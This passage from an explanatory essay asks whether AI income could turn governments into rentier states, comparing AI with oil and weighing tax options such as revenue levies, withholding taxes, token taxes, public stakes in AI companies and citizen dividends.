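Wages are 2% higher, so educating a worker pays slightly better than before. But the government is short of money, because its receipts have grown by 8% while the economy has grown by 11%.

In the full model, if public services expand by the 11.3% that people would want, output in the EU rises by 12% and the budget deficit grows by nearly 1% of output. If governments instead kept services at their present level, the deficit would shrink by 1.5% of output. Governments could expand services by 7.3% without increasing the deficit.

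Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, argues more optimistically that growth from AI will enlarge the tax base and pay for better public services. Tax receipts also grow in the model by Bastani and colleagues, but more slowly than the economy. Either way, these governments would have more reason to tax their people, which is the opposite of a rentier state's position.

The result depends on some tasks always needing people. If AI could do every task, no worker could earn more than the price of having AI do the same work, and wages would fall each time AI got cheaper. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a future in which wages rise at first and then collapse, some time before AI can do everything. The argument for an intelligence curse therefore depends on AI replacing nearly all workers. Partial automation could cause considerable hardship, but it would not make people worthless to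 the state.

### Soldiers and officials

A ruler may build schools that lose money if they help keep him in power. Suppose, as before, that power is worth $50 billion to him, and that spending $1 billion on schools wins him enough support to make him two percentage points less likely to lose power. That support is worth $1 billion to him.

| | Oil state | AI replaces workers | AI replaces workers, soldiers and officials |
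|---|---|---|---|
| Extra tax minus cost of schools | +$0.5bn | −$0.4bn | −$0.4bn |
| Value of the support they win | +$1.0bn | +$1.0bn | $0 |
| **Total** | **+$1.5bn** | **+$0.6bn** | **−$0.4bn** |

In the middle column, the schools no longer pay for themselves, but the ruler builds them anyway, because he still fears a revolt. He stops only when he has nothing to fear from his people. (The table assumes that schools win support and don't mainly help his opponents.)

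Rulers with oil money still need people to enforce their power. Oil-rich dictators spend heavily on their armies, but some soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd or may overthrow the ruler, as Libyan officers did in 1969. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their police. A ruler with AI that could watch everyone and fight would no longer need soldiers or police, but would depend on whoever controlled the AI.

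A ruler would also need much less reason to provide people with a comfortable life if AI and robots cut its cost from $20,000 a year to $5,000. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI companies may instead bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing more expensive while software and entertainment cost almost nothing.

### Does AI earn a rent?

An oilfield left untouched for ten years still holds its oil, but an AI model left alone that long would be worth very little because competitors would have built better ones. One company's income from AI can therefore run out, even though, as Drago and Laine say, the technology itself may never do so.

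Suppose a company spends $10 billion training a model and $8 billion running it for customers, who pay $20 billion in the year before a rival catches up. After running costs, the company keeps 60% of its sales. That is close to the share for the oilfield that costs $24 a barrel, where the rent is 63% of a $64 price. But the company has to train a new model every year to keep its customers. After training costs it has $2 billion left, or 10% of sales, and part of that is a normal return for a risky business. If the rival catches up after only six months and prices fall to running costs, the company earns $6 billion after running costs and never recovers the $10 billion it spent on training.

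Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make this kind of competition more likely. In a September 2025 interview (Cognitive Revolution, *Confronting the Intelligence Curse*), Drago said the best Chinese open-weight models were about six months behind the leading American models. In late 2026 they were still some months behind. Drago wants such models to spread, because a company with a monopoly on AI could keep raising its prices. He says cheap, widely available AI is necessary for avoiding the curse but not sufficient.

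Competition takes the rent away from AI companies and gives the savings to their customers, but it doesn't protect workers whose jobs AI can do. They lose those jobs just as surely when AI is cheap as when it is expensive, and probably sooner. Lost wages and growing rents are separate problems, although people who compare AI to oil tend to combine them.

Competition would also fail to remove the rent if one company's lead grew by itself. Drago thinks this could happen if AI improved its own successors so fast that nobody else could catch up. Even without such a leader, a rent can move to whoever owns something scarce that all AI companies need. In South Korea's chip boom, memory prices almost doubled in a year because data centres needed so many chips. Drago and Laine similarly expect landowners and energy companies to do well, and a site with cheap power is much more like an oilfield than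 a language model is.

Critics also ask who would buy the output if most people had no wages. Drago replies that companies would sell to governments and to each other. Chipmakers already sell memory chips to AI data centres, and the very rich might pay for projects such as colonising Mars. But consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, according to *Gradual Disempowerment*, so companies would have to replace most of their current demand or shrink while they adjusted. A government would also have good reason to keep its consumers spending.

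### How much governments now depend on work

Taxes on work still fund much of what governments do. Social security contributions made up 25.5% of tax revenue in the average OECD country in 2023, and personal income tax another 23.7%, according to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025). Together that is nearly half, although some of the income tax comes from pensions and investments. Corporate tax made up 11.9%, according to the tax news site RegFollower. To replace the other two, it would have to raise about five times as much.

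Countries differ in which of these taxes they rely on. According to the OECD's *Tax revenue context*, personal income tax provides about 40% of tax revenue in the United States and more than half in Denmark, while Germany and France lean more on social contributions. The OECD's *Financing of Social Protection* (2026) warns that labour income, which pays for most pensions and benefits, is under pressure from ageing populations and possibly from technology that replaces workers. An ageing country has fewer workers to support each pensioner, so its government depends more on each worker.

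Workers' share of global income has fallen by only 1.6 percentage points since 2004, according to an International Labour Organization estimate cited by TUAC (2026), which represents trade unions at the OECD. At that pace, a ten-point fall would take more than a century. Most of the years since 2004 came before AI could do much office work.

Drago and Laine suggest watching whether state revenue comes to resemble that of Norway, Saudi Arabia or Congo, with taxes on companies replacing income taxes. A growing share of corporate tax is a poor warning sign on its own, because the growth began too long ago for AI to explain it. Corporate tax averaged 17.3% of tax revenue across 135 jurisdictions in 2023, up from 12.3% in 2000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026).

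A government would also find it very hard to rely on taxing AI profits at ordinary rates. Taxes in the average OECD country come to about 34% of GDP. For AI companies to provide half of that, or 17% of GDP, at a 25% tax rate, their profits would have to equal 68% of GDP. At the 78% rate that Norway charges oil companies, profits of 22% of GDP would be enough.

Oil governments became rentiers because they owned the oil or forced companies to hand over nearly all the profit. AI profits belong to private companies, and a government that wants most of those profits has to pass a law that the companies will fight. The companies can also move their patents and software to a country with lower taxes, which they couldn't do with an oilfield. Most of the extra value from Korea's chip boom is also expected to stay with companies.

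AI income may do less harm to democracy if it stays private, because the government would have less money to buy support with. Andersen and Ross found that oil harmed democracy mainly after governments took control of it from Western companies in the 1970s. But private ownership would leave more money with AI companies, and Drago and Laine worry that these companies will gain the kind of economic power that only states have had.

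### Countries that only buy AI

Few countries have a leading AI company. *Position* lists American and Chinese firms as the leaders, followed by Mistral in France and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, which is already an oil state. Most other countries will pay for AI without being home to the companies that earn from it, so the comparison with a rentier state does not fit them. Their workers could lose wages to AI while the profits go abroad.

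Suppose a British company pays its staff £100 million a year, and the government collects £35 million of that in income tax and social contributions. The company replaces them with an AI service from an American company that charges £40 million a year. The fee is a business cost, so Britain's tax on company profits doesn't apply to it. The British company's profit rises by £60 million, and it pays 25% of that, or £15 million, in tax. The government therefore loses £20 million a year unless the workers find other jobs. If competition forces the company to pass on the saving in lower prices, the government loses the £15 million too, though customers save £60 million and will pay some tax when they spend it.

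*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a simulation of Britain, reaches a similar result for the whole country. The lasting profit goes to the owners of the AI as licence fees, and ordinary corporate tax collects almost nothing. Competition between AI companies would shrink those fees and benefit British customers, but leave the government with nothing to tax.

Bastani and colleagues also find that when foreigners own the machines, European governments end up with larger deficits even if they don't expand public services. The income leaves the country, so it escapes consumption taxes, and also capital taxes if governments tax owners where they live.

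A country that buys AI is therefore more like an oil importer. Cheap AI helps it as cheap oil does, as long as its people still have something to sell. Its government would depend heavily on its citizens' taxes, so it would have little reason to stop listening to them, but it might not be able to afford what they asked for.

### What oil suggests for democracies

Tsui and others found little political harm from oil in countries that were already secure democracies. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a similar result from a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti: most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. On this evidence, a large income from AI would be more dangerous in China, whose rulers don't face competitive elections, than in the United States.

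But almost no democracy has gone without its citizens' taxes. Of the 29 countries that Prichard and colleagues found relying least on ordinary taxes, only three counted as democracies. Many of the others were autocracies before they had oil, so this doesn't show that oil money ended democracy there. But we can't learn much from Norway about a country where AI companies fund nearly all of the government, because Norway's people still pay for most of theirs.

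Drago makes a similar point in the interview, noting that Norwegians still had work to do after their country found oil. He thinks full automation would strain a government more than oil does, and he doubts that American institutions are strong enough to withstand it.

His interviewer, Gus Docker, pointed out that governments still protect pensioners, who produce little. Drago answered that pensioners have a claim on the system because they have worked and paid into it for about 40 years, and that American workers won much better treatment for retired people through unrest in the 1930s. He fears a world in which everyone is a pensioner for life and each election decides what they get.

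This answer is only partly convincing. Retired people can't go on strike, and their pensions survive largely because they vote in large numbers. Governments also support children and disabled people who have never paid in. Votes can therefore protect people whose work isn't needed. Nobody knows whether they would still do so if nobody's work were needed and the money came from a few very powerful companies.

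Drago does not think economic incentives determine everything. He mentions George Washington, who gave up power when he might have kept it, and British voters, who chose to leave the European Union despite warnings about the economic cost. But he argues that it is risky to rely on such choices every time.

In a settled democracy, the more likely harm is that the government spends the money badly. In Colombia, which held elections throughout, municipalities improved services much more when their own taxes rose than when oil royalties did. Governments might spend taxes from a few distant AI companies as carelessly as royalties, and people who paid no tax themselves might be slower to complain.

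*Gradual Disempowerment* also warns against relying on redistribution. If governments tax AI companies and pay the money to citizens, people who once had some economic power over the government come to depend on it for their income. When Alaska's governor halved the oil dividend in 2016, most Alaskans had wages to fall back on.

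## Ways to tax and share income from AI

Norway can tax its oil companies at 78%, but income from AI is harder to locate than income from an oilfield. A company may develop a model in California, run it on computers in Ireland, hold the rights to it through a subsidiary in a low-tax country and sell it to customers in Britain. All four countries might try to tax the rent, and a government that succeeds still has to settle who decides how to spend the revenue.

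### A licence fee of 100

Suppose British businesses pay £100 million a year in licence fees to an American AI company that has no office or staff in Britain. The table shows how much four taxes would raise from those fees.

| Tax | What it falls on | Britain collects |
|---|---|---|
| 25% profit tax | Profits that companies make in Britain | £0 |
| 15% robot tax | Income from robots that work in Britain | £0 |
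| 10% revenue levy | The AI company's sales in Britain | £10m |
| 30% withholding tax | Licence fees that leave Britain | £30m |

The profit tax does not apply to the fee because the British businesses deduct it as a cost. The robot tax would raise money only if the businesses also had robots, and even then it would not tax the fee. Under a withholding tax, the customer sends part of the fee to the tax office rather than to the AI company. But tax treaties usually cap such taxes well below 30%, and the treaty between Britain and the United States sets the rate on royalties at zero.

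The AI company pays the revenue levy but may pass the cost on to its customers. If competition has already pushed its price down to its costs, it has to charge about £111 million to keep £100 million after the levy, so its customers bear the whole levy. They also deduct the extra £11 million from their taxable profits, which costs the government nearly £3 million in tax. A company without competitors has already set the price that earns it the most, so it has less to gain from raising it. If running costs are 40% of the price and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, its most profitable price after the levy is only about 2% higher, and it bears nearly four fifths of the levy.

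A revenue levy also doesn't deduct the company's costs. At 10%, the imaginary AI company that made a $2 billion profit on $20 billion of sales would owe its entire profit. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested a levy of about 3% on revenue.

### A simulated Britain

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* tests these taxes on a model of Britain in which foreign companies own the AI. In the model, licence fees come to about 13% of output. That figure depends on an assumed profit margin, and leading AI companies were still losing money when the paper came out in June 2026.

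| Tax | Revenue as a share of output | Share of Britain's capital that foreigners end up owning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 69% |
| 15% robot tax | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% withholding tax, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |
| Robot tax and levy on AI | 5.2% | 48% |

The levy on AI is worse at reaching the rent than it looks. A tenth of the licence fees would be only 1.3% of output. The levy collects nearly three times as much because it falls on all the value that AI produces in Britain, not only on the fees, as the withholding tax does.

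Foreigners end up owning so much because, in the basic model, they can only spend the fees on buying British companies. When they can take all of the money home as goods instead, their share falls to zero, but Britain invests less and its output is at least a quarter lower.

The levy depends on where customers are, so an AI company can't escape it by moving its computers abroad, but it can book its British sales through a low-tax country. In the simulation, with several taxes in force, a company that can do this easily cuts Britain's revenue from 7.6% of output to 5.3%. The company may also offer less in Britain. If it responds modestly in this way to the levy and the withholding tax, output ends up about a fifth lower. The paper calls the size of that loss illustrative, but if it were right, the taxes would cost Britain more than they raised.

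The United States opposes taxes of this kind because they fall mainly on American companies. In 2020 Britain introduced a 2% tax on the revenue of search engines, social media and online marketplaces, and the United States threatened tariffs over this and similar taxes. Canada and India have since repealed theirs.

A levy worth 3.7% of output would provide about a tenth of Britain's tax revenue, which is too little to turn Britain into a rentier state. But if AI replaced most workers and the levy had to pay for most public services, the government would depend on a few foreign companies.

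### The token tax

The token tax in *Position* is a percentage charge on what AI companies bill for tokens. At a rate of 10%, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe 10 cents to the government of the country where the customer used the model. Small AI companies and anyone selling AI to other businesses would not pay the tax.

That last exemption is meant to protect investment, but it leaves most of the problem unaddressed. The tax would collect nothing from the £100 million in the example, because businesses pay those fees. A company could replace its staff with AI and owe no token tax, although VAT would still apply to whatever it sold to consumers. Britain and many other countries already charge VAT on foreign online subscriptions, so a token tax would work much like a higher rate of VAT on chatbots.

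*Position* warns that companies may under-report their tokens, and proposes that the cloud companies that run the models check the reports against their own records. If that fails, the tax office would charge for a typical number of tokens, much as Norway taxes some oil at an official price instead of the one a company reports. As a last resort, auditors would examine the model itself. The paper acknowledges that researchers have not yet solved the first two steps. It also offers no ready way to tax a company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers, though it suggests that governments keep a register of advanced chips.

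Much of this checking seems unnecessary if the tax is a percentage of the bill, because tax officials need to see only the bill. Token counts matter more for a fixed charge per token, which the American businessman Mark Cuban has proposed. Dave Friedman, a critic of Cuban's plan, points out that AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could lower the count without changing the service. He also says that prices per token have fallen about 200-fold a year. At that pace, a fixed charge that starts at 10% of the price would be 20 times the price a year later.

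Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, objects that an American token tax would make foreign models more attractive. This is a good argument against taxing only American companies, but a British tax on all AI sales in Britain would treat American and Chinese models alike.

A tax on consumers has an advantage over royalties because it gives a government a reason to want people to have money to spend. But like VAT in the Gulf, it may do little to give people a say in how they are governed.

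### Public stakes in American AI companies

A government can also own part of the companies. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would take half the shares of the largest American AI companies through a one-time tax and put them in a sovereign wealth fund. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. That is close to what Alaska paid its residents in 2026.

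The fund might have to sell shares to make these payments, because many fast-growing companies pay their shareholders little cash. If it sold 5% of its remaining shares every year, after 14 years it would have sold about half of them, along with their votes.

The bill is also much harsher on investors than Norway's oil tax. If a company spent $100 million on a model now worth $130 million, its owners would keep $65 million and lose $35 million on the investment. Under Norway's special tax, the same investment would still make money. A tax on existing shares can't undo past investment, but investors may fear that Congress will impose another. Critics told The Center Square, a news service, that the bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive AI work abroad.

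Sanders wants the public to have power as well as money. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and could block decisions that harmed Americans. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Citizens would therefore have a say only through politicians, and a president with allies on the commission would gain a lot of influence over the companies. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) are more hopeful. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, they argue that critics of public stakes overlook their civic benefits.

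Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested a much smaller stake. He wants each leading American AI developer to give 5% of its shares to a fund like Alaska's, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. OpenAI's contribution would be worth about $42.6 billion. If the fund paid out 5% of that each year, each American would get about $6 a year. If all the companies in Sanders's bill gave 5% of their shares, each American would get about $100 a year.

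President Trump has said that a partnership between AI companies and the public "would be a beautiful thing" (Axios, *Trump*, 2026). But in June, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) noted that there was no legal mechanism for one. Talks with OpenAI were still very preliminary in early July. Anthropic was not taking part in the plan, according to *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026).

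Even a small government stake in an AI company could affect regulation. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that the government would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and poor profits. Governments have a similar conflict of interest when they own the oil company whose safety and pollution they are supposed to regulate.

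### Dividends and personal accounts

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposes a public wealth fund and calls for higher taxes on capital gains and on companies' AI earnings. It describes these ideas as "early and exploratory". Some critics called them a cover for "regulatory nihilism", according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) proposes giving every working-age American an investment account, partly funded with shares in AI companies. A 2025 law already gives $1,000 accounts to children born in the United States from 2025 to 2028, though not in AI shares. At a return of 5% a year, $1,000 grows to about $2,400 in 18 years. Anthropic accepts that accounts would grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon. It lists taxes on AI use, wealth funds and a basic income only as possibilities for a time of record unemployment,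 and says it is not yet ready to advocate any of them.

The form of the payment affects how much control citizens have. A legislature can cut a yearly dividend, as Alaskans found, whereas a government would have to take shares out of people's accounts to undo Anthropic's plan. But owning a few shares gives a person little influence over a company, and whoever manages the accounts would probably cast the votes. Neither kind of dividend makes the government need its citizens' taxes. Paying the money out in full and then taxing some of it back, as *Oil to Cash* proposes, might at least make people watch what the government does with the taxes.

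### South Korea's chip windfall

South Korea can collect much of its AI windfall through ordinary taxes, because Samsung and SK hynix are based there. In May 2026 Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, proposed returning part of the extra tax revenue to the public as a "citizen dividend". He argued that the whole country had built the industry over half a century, so the gains should not go only to a few companies.

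Kim compared his plan with Norway's, according to Financial News (2026). But Norway saves its oil money and spends only the return. The Bank of Korea's estimates imply that the government's share of the boom is about 179 trillion won. Sharing it all would give each Korean a one-time payment of about 3.5 million won. Saving it and spending 3% a year would give each about 100,000 won every year. A dividend paid directly from tax receipts would also shrink when chip prices fell.

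Investors reacted badly to the proposal (AsiaNews, *Govt policy chief calls for AI profit sharing*), and opposition politicians attacked it. President Lee Jae-myung replied that Kim had meant extra tax revenue, not company profits (Korea Economic Daily, *Lee Says Kim's AI Dividend Proposal Was About Extra Tax Revenue*). Lee's office had already called the idea Kim's personal opinion, and on 14 May it denied that the government was reviewing any such payment (Korea Times, *Cheong Wa Dae denies any ongoing review on 'public dividends'*).

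### Countries with no AI companies

Customers around the world would help fund a dividend that only Americans received. *Position* presents the token tax as a way for countries without AI companies to get a share, since each would tax its own users. The sums may be small in poor countries. Suppose people and businesses in a country of 20 million spend $100 million a year on foreign AI services, or $5 per person. A 10% tax would raise $10 million, or 50 cents per person. If AI also replaced 100,000 call-centre workers who had each paid $500 a year in tax, the government would lose $50 million a year.

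Such a country can also avoid the fees. Chinese companies give away strong open-weight models, and *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* presents these as a way to escape American retaliation that leaves nothing to tax. The country may lose less revenue than this suggests. If competition cut Britain's £100 million of licence fees to £20 million, and British businesses kept the saving, a 25% profit tax would collect an extra £20 million, twice what the 10% levy would have raised on the original fees. If they passed the saving on, their customers would gain instead.

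Small countries that want to tax AI would be safer acting together. *Position* suggests regional agreements and points out that the European Union passed its data-protection and AI laws despite American opposition.

A country with savings can also buy shares in foreign AI companies. Norway's fund already owns shares in thousands of companies around the world, and MGX, an investment fund linked to Abu Dhabi, backed OpenAI's record funding round, according to the newsletter AI Fire. Abu Dhabi's rulers could therefore replace some of their oil income with AI income, and would need their citizens' taxes no more than before.
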